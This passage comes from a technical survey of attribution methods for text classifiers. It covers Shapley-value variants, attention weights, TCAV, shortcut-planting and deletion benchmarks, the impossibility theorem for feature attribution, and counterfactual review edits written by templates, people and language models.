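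Janzing and colleagues reduce the dispute to two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal and are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The classifier is f = x₁, so it doesn't use x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores for the two inputs add up to the difference, 0.5.

| Available inputs | Conditional average of f | Interventional average of f |
|---|---|---|
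| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, because observing that x₂ is 1 lets us infer that x₁ is also 1, whereas setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁. In the conditional version, x₂ raises the average by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its score is 0.25, and x₁ also scores 0.25. In the interventional version, adding x₂ does not change the average in either order, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 0.5.

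This result is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values give 0 to a member who never contributes. Janzing and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to v, the averages in the table, and not to the classifier f. In the conditional column, x₂ does contribute, because it carries information about x₁. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as a computational shortcut. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the correct choice, and that researchers who tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely were making SHAP worse.

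The other side objects that the shortcut runs the classifier on impossible inputs. Computing the 0.5 in the third row requires running f on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds a serious difficulty with each kind of score. Interventional scores depend on how a classifier behaves outside its data, and conditional scores require an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other. With text, filling the gaps with words from unrelated texts produces nonsense. A language model can fill them with words that fit the remaining ones, which makes the text readable but moves the scores closer to conditional ones. A word that the classifier ignores can then receive a nonzero score because it helps the language model predict a word that the classifier uses.

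Consider a second classifier, g = x₂, which gives the same output as f on every input that occurs. The conditional version gives x₁ and x₂ 0.25 each for both classifiers. The interventional version gives the whole 0.5 to x₁ for f and to x₂ for g. Its scores differ between the classifiers only because it runs them on combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur. Whether that is a strength depends on whether one wants to know how the classifier works or what its outputs correlate with in the data.

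### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose choosing between interventional and conditional scores according to purpose. They describe interventional scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores, which they call observational, as "true to the data". They support each claim with an experiment.

The first experiment used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, set the features to their averages one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, β(x − μ), which is exactly how much the output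 changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the interventional score means but provides little evidence about which score is better.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. The model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes and not the others. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. A different type of model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional scores. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

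Conditional scores can be useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a conditional score because it correlates with some of the inputs. An auditor might use the same method to look for traces of a protected characteristic that developers had left out. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, a 2021 reply, makes a related criticism of Chen and colleagues' preference for explaining the model in most applications. It argues that being true to the model separates the model from the setting where it is used, which doesn't help anyone assess its impact on real populations.

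In the politician example, the choice of score depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to the name needs the interventional score, since a conditional score could credit the name merely because it tends to appear alongside harsh adjectives.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes an alternative to both versions that uses a causal graph of the inputs. Its value function is the average output after an intervention sets the available inputs and its effects propagate through the graph. In the two-input example, x₂ gets 0 if it is a copy of x₁, or if both copy a hidden third variable, because setting x₂ then does not change x₁. If x₁ is a copy of x₂, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so x₂ gets 0.25. This 0.25 is entirely an indirect effect, whereas interventional Shapley values include only direct effects.

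The paper's example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The interventional scores are the same for a 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is warm for winter. The causal version gives the season part of the credit because the season influences the temperature. How much credit it gets is again a choice. Averaging over all orders gives the season half of the indirect effect, and counting only the orders in which causes come before their consequences gives it the whole effect. In the two-input example with x₁ as the copy, the second rule would give all 0.5 to the input that the classifier does not use.

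Recent work has added more versions without settling the dispute. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that conditional scores can mislead people about the data as well. In its example, patients eat breakfast before a diabetes test, and their glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 units and a diabetic patient who ate no carbohydrate. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrate are therefore less likely to have diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a negative score, which wrongly suggests that it protects against the disease. As with the three-star reviews, the association comes from holding a common effect fixed, in this case the glucose reading.

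Martin and Haufe's remedy is to set the other features by intervention and only observe the feature under study, which brings the score of carbohydrate to 0. They criticise *Causal Shapley Values* because its scores for carbohydrate remain negative. But their scores describe how the features relate to the illness, while those in *Causal Shapley Values* describe a model's output. The negative score is correct as a description of the model, because a good model of diabetes lowers its estimate if the breakfast was larger and the reading is the same. Martin and Haufe's method also needs a known graph and assumes that each variable has the same meaning throughout the data, which isn't true of a variable such as the fifth word of a text.

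*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from data and lowers the scores of features with little estimated causal effect on the target. If a classifier relies on formatting marks that have no effect on the diagnosis, this would shrink their scores even though they drive the output, and an auditor could miss them.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional scores but still describes the choice of value function as "not a settled matter". Even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function, as *Null importance* (2026) stresses. Under the formula β(x − μ), for instance, a feature that a linear model uses heavily gets 0 whenever its value is average.

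### Attention weights

Attention weights are a by-product of the computation in BERT and in large language models. To update the vector at one position, a layer scores how well that position matches each position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. Many visualisations colour each word by its weight. The smaller of the two original BERT models produces 144 sets of weights for every text, so whoever makes the visualisation has to choose which sets to show or how to combine them.

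Reading these weights changes nothing in the text or the network. Each weight is one position's share of one average. How much the position contributes to that average also depends on its vector. For example, if "delicious" has a weight of 0.88 and a vector that pushes the score up by 0.1, while "superb" has a weight of 0.12 and a vector that pushes it up by 2, their contributions are about 0.09 and 0.24. In later layers, the vector at the position of "superb" also contains information from other words.

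The criticism that attention weights are only correlational is justified. The text determines both the weights and the output, so the weight on praise words may be high whenever the output is positive, even if changing that weight would not change the output. Testing for an effect requires setting the weight to another value and rerunning the rest of the network.

### TCAV and ConceptSHAP

TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, scores concepts instead of tokens, starting from texts that people have labelled as having or lacking the concept. It runs them through the network, collects their representations, and fits a linear separator between the two groups. The separator supplies a direction v_C, which stands for "more of the concept". The version that Abraham and colleagues use computes, for each class k and text x, the gradient of the class score in that direction:

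TCAVₖ(C; x) = ∇fₖ(φ(x)) · v_C

Here φ(x) is the text's representation, and fₖ is the part of the network that turns it into a score for class k. The formula gives the rate at which that score would change if the representation moved slightly along v_C, which is a causal claim about the network. Earlier, the analyst named v_C after the concept because it separates existing texts, and that step is correlational.

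The restaurant classifier from the previous section, which scores reviews as 0.2 + 0.6F and ignores the service, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, one for food and one for service. A simple way to find a service direction is to take the average representation of reviews that praise the service and subtract the average of those that don't. The difference is 1 for service and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for food, because the two kinds of praise usually occur together. The gradient is 0.6 for food and 0 for service, so the TCAV score for service is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the same as CONEXP.

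A separator that used only the service number would give the correct direct effect of 0. Sometimes no such separator is available, because a network that doesn't need the service number may encode little information about it in its representation. The fitted separator then has to rely on food, and labelling more reviews from the same archive wouldn't help.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among concepts. It first requires a complete set of concepts, meaning that a predictor using only these concepts reaches a chosen accuracy. In a simplified version for the restaurant reviews, the value of a set of concepts is the share of reviews for which one can correctly guess, from these concepts alone, whether the classifier gave 0.8 or 0.2. This share is 50 per cent with no concepts, 90 per cent with service, and 100 per cent with food or with both. Service adds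 40 points if it comes first and none if it comes after food, so it gets the average, 20 of the 50 points, although the classifier ignores it.

This calculation varies the information available to a predictor but leaves the reviews unchanged. The score measures how useful a concept is for predicting the classifier's output. Abraham and colleagues list both TCAV and ConceptSHAP as methods that do not control for confounding concepts.

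### Reading token scores as concept effects

Token scores are better justified than these concept scores as long as people read them as statements about tokens. But an analyst who sees high scores for "delicious" and "superb" will often report that the food drove the prediction, and one who sees low scores may conclude that it didn't. In the first example, deletion gives both words a score of 0, yet rewriting the review to criticise the food, without either word, would lower the output from 1 to 0.

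Adding up the scores of all the words that express a concept doesn't solve the problem. If the review also contained "tasty", and any one of the three words were enough for the classifier to output 1, SHAP would give each word a third. The scores of "delicious" and "superb" would add up to two thirds, although deleting both would leave the classifier's output at 1.

Deleting "friendly" at most removes the praise of the service, whereas most people have in mind a change from praise to criticism. It also leaves the words about the food unchanged, so no token score includes the effect a rude waiter might have had on what the reviewer wrote about the food. Some concepts, such as an ironic or formal style, can run through a whole text and have no words of their own to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches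 of the picture can't reveal the reason, because the tone is in all of them.

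## Testing attribution scores where the cause is known

Looking at the highlighted words rarely shows whether token scores pick out the words that drive a classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods explaining BERT's output for the same sentence from a film review. One method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that BERT associates certain names with a label could cite this sentence for or against the suspicion, depending on the method. Testing the methods properly requires a classifier whose reasons are already known.

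### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers by planting the reason in the training data. A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learns from its training data and that fails once the data change slightly. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". To plant artificial shortcuts, the researchers sampled texts from a dataset, inserted invented marker tokens at random positions, and gave each text the label that the markers dictated, whatever the text said. These additions made the dataset 20 per cent larger. The researchers used three rules:

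- Single token: each label has its own marker.
- Token in context: these markers count only if a third marker is also present.
- Ordered pair: both labels' markers are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Before testing any explanations, they checked that the classifiers had learned the rules, using test texts that all contained markers and whose labels depended only on the markers. Classifiers trained with the planted texts were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while those trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. The markers therefore drive the output of the classifiers trained with the planted texts when they are run on these test texts.

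A good method should rank the markers above all other tokens. For a shortcut with two tokens, precision is the share of the two top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table gives the average precision on film-review sentences of about 20 tokens for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
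|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

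The first two rows use the same gradients but combine the rates for a token's vector into one score differently. Taking the length of the list of rates (the square root of the summed squares) made the gradient the best method for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests across three datasets. Taking the mean, in which positive and negative rates cancel, gave a precision below 0.5 in all nine tests. The length has no sign, so it shows that a token matters but not which class it supports.

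Gradients succeeded even though they vanish where the output has flattened out. When the flattening comes from converting class scores into probabilities, it shrinks all the gradients in a text by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to solve the problem of vanishing gradients, but it did badly on BERT with the baseline of zeros that they suggested for text.

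The ranking of methods also changes with the rule. On the LSTM, every method except the mean gradient found the single token almost every time, so that test hardly distinguishes them. Gradient times input came third for the token in context and first for the ordered pair, while Integrated Gradients with a placeholder baseline fell from first to fourth. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method finds one marker and misses the other. On a dataset of toxic comments, someone explaining the LSTM by gradient length would have had to read an average of 26 tokens down the ranking to find both markers of the token-in-context rule.

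Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. The planted markers are also easier to find than most real cues because they determine the label on their own. A method that misses them is hard to trust, but one that finds them may still score words with a modest influence inaccurately.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Someone who has to explain an existing classifier can't plant a shortcut in it, but can delete the words that a method ranks highest and see whether the output falls. *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), uses two measures of this kind:

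comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the full text x, and r is the set of words the explanation selects. High comprehensiveness means that removing these words greatly lowers the probability. Low sufficiency means that these words alone give almost as high a probability as the full text. For token scores, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the results.

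The review containing "delicious" and "superb", either of which is enough for a score of 1, shows why both measures are necessary. An explanation that selects only "delicious" has an ideal sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "superb" keeps the output at 1. Selecting both words raises comprehensiveness to 1.

On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.19, simple gradients 0.14 and random scores 0.06. LIME has an advantage on this measure because both involve removing words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried random sets of words, kept the set with the best sufficiency, and beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons with a similar amount of computation. A method that optimises a measure directly will score well on it, so the score is no longer an independent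 check.

The measures also run the classifier on texts unlike any it saw in training. Critics often object that the output may fall because a text with half its words missing is strange, not because the missing words were important. Hase and colleagues find this imprecise, because for one fixed classifier the removal certainly caused the change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder. Every explanation then depends on the output for a lone mask token. Because this input never occurred in the sentiment data, the output depends largely on chance factors such as the random numbers from which training started.

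The way words are replaced also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and measured the classifier's accuracy each time. For BERT on film-review sentences, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

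Explanations often scored worse after this training. In a task where BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another, random search before the training found sets of words that made BERT slightly more confident than the complete text did, with an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points. After the training, the best sets averaged 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when incomplete texts are unfamiliar to the classifier, because it is then easier to find words that push its confidence to an extreme.

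But training on incomplete texts produces a different classifier, which doesn't help someone who has to explain the one already in use. It can also introduce new dependencies. Suppose the correct label of a restaurant review depends only on the food, and 90 per cent of reviews that praise the service also praise the food. A classifier given only complete reviews can ignore the service. When the words about food are missing, the words about service are the best remaining evidence for the label, so a classifier trained on incomplete texts can learn to use them. A deletion test may then attribute to the service an influence that it has only in incomplete texts, much as conditional Shapley values can attribute influence to an input the classifier doesn't use.

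Recent tests on large language models still rely on deletion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets tokens' vectors to zero in models such as Llama 3.1, a kind of replacement that BERT handled badly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares LIME, gradient times input and other methods on six models, but with only seven prompts. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with whitespace. It reports that on hate-speech data, replacing the few explicit terms that Integrated Gradients selects greatly reduces accuracy, but that the method overlooks words whose importance depends on context. Tests with planted shortcuts revealed the same weakness in several methods, which found one decisive word more reliably than a combination of words. Deletion tests provide no known cause to compare the scores with, so they cannot show whether the rankings found for BERT hold for large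 language models.

### The dispute over attention weights

In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, attention weights had lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven datasets. But on film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the passages people marked as evidence, so they were convincing even though they were not especially faithful.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already tested attention by intervention. They trained LSTMs with a single attention layer, kept the vectors for each text fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", yet the output was 0.01 both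 times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading. In some cases, such as when the LSTM detected diabetes in a patient's record, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

The experiment shows that the output often doesn't depend on where the weight lies, but "waste" may still have influenced it. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position's vector, so the vectors at "waste" and "was" may both encode the complaint. If each alone would lower the score by 2, any weighted average of the two also lowers it by 2. Deleting "waste" from the text, however, would change both vectors. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace report that for long film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 in the LSTM and about 0.65 in a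 simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the evidence from correlations but not the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from altering the attention weights. A network computes these weights with parameters learned jointly with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 weights and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

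They then checked whether the networks needed attention. Giving every word the same weight hardly affected accuracy on two news datasets, so altering the weights there can't show whether attention explains the predictions. On the remaining datasets, they managed to train complete networks to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights, but these differed less from the originals than the weights Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the imitator's weights. For distinguishing two types of anaemia, however, the imitator's weights worked as well as the originals.

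The last test shows that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, since they mark words that help predict the label. But a second network's success is evidence about the data, while a causal explanation must identify what the first network's output depended on. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also points out that unless one knows which explanations are plausible for a dataset, one can't tell whether very different weights are a false explanation or a second valid one. The imitation method may not extend to other tasks either, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get it to produce different weights for question answering or for inference between sentences.

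Attention can still be part of a better score. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) finds that shortcuts can change the weights of an attention head (one of the units that compute attention) and the head's effect on the class scores. Its method identifies the relevant heads, then scores tokens using each head's weights and what the head does with the tokens' vectors.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

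All these experiments test particular methods on particular classifiers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone could infer from an attribution score without further knowledge of the classifier. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one input changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem has three conditions:

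- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the difference from the average baseline output) and linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
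- The possible models include ones that combine either behaviour near the actual input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

For any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the score alone, let p be its worst-case probability of being right among models with the first behaviour, and q the same for the second. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit (p = q = 0.5), as does always choosing the first behaviour (p = 1, q = 0).

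In a model with one input, a score that satisfies completeness doesn't determine how the output changes near the input's actual value. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the model outputs 0.8 at 1 and 0.2 at 0. Completeness forces the score to be 0.6, the difference between the two outputs. Around 1, the output could be rising, falling or flat, and the score would be the same. More generally, one can choose any behaviour near the actual input and then adjust the output at the baseline to produce any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

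The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word, because a word is either present or absent. But a similar ambiguity arises when words interact. Three classifiers can give a review with both "delicious" and "superb" a score of 1, and one with neither a score of 0, and differ only when one word is missing:

| Classifier | Output with one word | SHAP score of each word | Effect of deleting one word |
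|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A SHAP score of 0.5 therefore doesn't reveal what deleting the word would do. Running the classifier once without the word does.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so the scores might still be informative for every model that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. They used the scores to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

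*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution scores for internal features of language models instead of words. It scored 116 features that an auxiliary network had isolated, changed each one and measured the effect. The SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, so they were somewhat informative about importance, but they showed no significant correlation with the direction.

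The result is also consistent with the planted-shortcut tests, where Integrated Gradients and LIME often succeeded. Those tests measured whether a decisive token ranks first, which is a different task from predicting the response to a small change. The theorem doesn't cover LIME. The plain gradient is, by definition, reliable for sufficiently small changes. Scoring groups of inputs together may also avoid some failures. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. In the table above, deleting both praise words together lowers the output by 1 for all three classifiers. This group score is correct for each classifier but doesn't show how the words interact.

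Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, any noticeable rise covers a region of inputs, and enough random trials will find it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs give a more than 90 per cent probability of detecting whether a 5 per cent change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Questions about deleting particular words take fewer runs to answer. In a text of 20 tokens, deleting each token takes 20 runs and deleting each pair another 190, which would be enough to distinguish the three classifiers in the table.

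## Changing one concept in a text: the difficulties and the methods

Deleting tokens from a text shows only how those tokens affect the classifier's prediction. Measuring the effect of a concept, such as how a review describes the service, requires writing the review as it would have been if the service had been different. This is hard because no single word in a text determines a concept.

### Why a concept is hard to isolate

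A concept is usually spread over many words, so changing only the obvious ones leaves traces of the original. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o turn negative film reviews into positive ones. One reviewer had called a film the worst and said he was kind enough to give it "a 2 instead of a 1". GPT-4o's rewrite described the film as the best but kept the 2. A classifier that relies on numerical ratings would still classify the review as negative.

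One way to look for traces of the concept's old value is to train a second classifier to guess it from the edited texts. Accurate guesses don't necessarily mean that the edit failed. In the restaurant archive from the earlier sections, food and service agree in 90 per cent of reviews, so even if an editor deletes every word about the service, the classifier can usually guess its old value from the words about the food. If good management explains both kinds of praise, the edit should leave the words about the food unchanged.

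The causal graph determines which other concepts should change along with the edited one, but grammar and logic can also require changes to the wording. When the waiter in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes friendly, "but" no longer makes sense, so Gat and colleagues replace it with "and" in their example of a correct counterfactual. If the word "but" influences the classifier's prediction, the measured effect of the service includes that influence. This seems right, since a guest with nothing to criticise would be unlikely to write "but".

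Some combinations of concepts are rare. If an editor turns praise of the service into criticism and keeps the praise of the food, the edited review has a combination found in only 5 per cent of the archive. The classifier was trained on few such texts, so its output on them may be less reliable. Other combinations are impossible. For example, a review of a home delivery can't praise the waiter. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the editor and lets it mark an edit as infeasible. This prevents nonsensical edits, but the resulting average covers only the texts that the editor was able to change.

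The list of things to hold fixed is also open-ended. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change, and few analysts would think to list spelling among the concepts of a restaurant review. An instruction to change nothing else covers spelling in principle, but nobody can check a rewrite for every possible unintended change.

Finally, the same concept change can be worded in many ways. "Rude waiter" can become "friendly waiter", "attentive service" or "the staff could not have been kinder", and the classifier may score each differently. The individual effect, ICaCE, is an average over all the texts the guest might have written, and a single rewrite is only one of them.

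### Templates and keyword swaps

The easiest solution is to avoid real texts. An analyst writes a template such as "The food was ___ and the waiter was ___" and fills each gap with praise or criticism. This gives four sentences in which food and service are independent by construction. The classifier scores reviews as 0.2 + 0.6F, where F is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 otherwise. It therefore gives the two sentences with a friendly waiter 0.8 and 0.2, and the two with a rude waiter the same scores. The difference between the averages is 0, which is the correct direct effect of the service, whereas the same comparison in the archive gave 0.48. Feder and colleagues tested their method partly on a corpus made from templates.

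Four concepts with three values each require 81 sentences per template, which a program can generate instantly. But guests don't write like this. The result is exact for the template sentences but may not hold for longer reviews, in which a complaint about the waiter takes up a paragraph or is implied by a joke.

Some datasets combine ordinary text with a part that is easy to replace. In the mathematics task of *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation*, a separate sentence states an opinion, so an edit only has to replace or remove that sentence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses questions that mostly state each attribute of a person in its own clause, and prompts the editing model to leave every other clause unchanged. Such edits change only the intended concept because the texts state their concepts separately, which restaurant reviews rarely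 do.

Replacing keywords in finished texts works for names and some pronouns, but less well for opinions. Another of the negative film reviews attacked anyone who thought the acting was "great" and the casting "superb". Both words have to change to make the review positive, but a program that replaces negative words would miss them. GPT-4o changed them to "terrible" and "uninspired". Gat and colleagues add that keyword methods cover few cases and are hard to transfer to other languages. In French, for instance, changing a waiter to a waitress also means changing the adjectives that describe her.

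### Human editors

People can handle a "but" or a sarcastic compliment when they edit a text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label would fit, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They wanted to train classifiers that depend less on accidental cues, and asking for a new label suits that purpose. However, a worker who makes a negative review positive may change what it says about the acting, the plot and the ending. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two versions then reflects the joint effect of all these changes.

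To measure the effect of one concept, an analyst has to name that concept in the instructions to annotators. The annotators of *CEBaB*, for example, had to change the service from positive to negative. But even a careful annotator has to guess. She doesn't know whether a guest who complained about a rude waiter would have mentioned a friendly one, since people complain about rudeness more readily than they report ordinary politeness. Toker and colleagues call human-written counterfactuals an imperfect proxy because they come from an annotator and not from an intervention in the process that produced the original text. They are also expensive, which limits how many concepts and texts an analyst can cover.

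### Trained editors

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is a version of GPT-2, a smaller language model, trained on pairs of related sentences to edit text. The user chooses a type of change, such as negation or a replaced word, and can mark where in the sentence it should happen. This produces many varied edits with little effort. But the type of change does not determine which concept changes. A negation can alter what a review says about the food, the service or neither, so someone still has to work out which concept, if any, each edit has changed.

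Gat and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5 to edit named concepts, using restaurant reviews paired with the versions that annotators had written for *CEBaB*. It edited a review in 0.84 seconds, compared with 2.45 seconds for ChatGPT, and its edits gave somewhat more accurate explanations. However, someone must first pay for the human edits, and an editor trained on restaurant reviews won't be able to change the experience described in a job application.

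### Prompting a large language model

A large language model needs no training pairs and can attempt any change that someone can describe. Gat and colleagues derive the instructions for the model from the causal graph. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", for example, the question is what a three-class classifier would have output if the waiter had been friendly. The class probabilities in this example are invented.

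In their graph for restaurant reviews, food, service, ambiance and noise have unobserved common causes but don't influence one another. As explained earlier, the analyst has to hold food, ambiance and noise fixed, but not the star rating. A suitable prompt would be:

> Edit the review so that it praises the service instead of criticising it. Keep what it says about the food and the ambiance. The review does not mention noise, so do not mention it either. Change nothing else.

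If the graph had an arrow from service to food, this prompt would still be right for the direct effect. A prompt for the total effect would let the food change, like the sore throat in the earlier example.

The prompt can also include examples. Gat and colleagues tried it with three human edits of the same aspect, so that twelve edits were enough for all four aspects. The analyst then asks for several versions and runs the classifier on each:

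| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Version 1: "Excellent lobster and decor, and a friendly waiter." | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Version 2: "Excellent lobster and decor, and the waiter was kind." | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Version 3: "Excellent lobster and decor, and attentive service." | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
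| Version 4: "Excellent lobster and a friendly waiter." | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Version 4 no longer mentions the decor, so it changes two concepts and the analyst should discard it. The probabilities for the other three versions average 0.03 for "negative", 0.12 for "neutral" and 0.85 for "positive". Subtracting the original text's probabilities gives estimated effects of −0.27, −0.28 and +0.55. Including version 4 would lower the estimated effect on "positive" to +0.51.

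With a single version, the estimated effect on "positive" would have been anywhere between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the wording. Averaging over several versions reduces this variation and takes little extra time. In Gat and colleagues' measurements, ChatGPT took 2.45 seconds to write one version and 2.95 seconds to write ten.

To estimate a total effect, the other concepts also have to change in the right share of texts, as with the sore throat. In the friendly-waiter graph, 90 per cent of guests praise the food after good service and 10 per cent after bad service. Suppose a language model rewrites a large sample of reviews so that the service is bad, and 70 per cent of the rewrites still praise the food. The classifier with scores of 0.2 + 0.6F then gives the rewrites an average score of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The average after good service is 0.74, so the estimated effect is only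 0.12. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites. If those that praise the food get 10 per cent of the total weight and the others get 90 per cent, the average becomes 0.26, which gives the correct effect of 0.48. But the analyst has to get the 10 per cent figure from another source.

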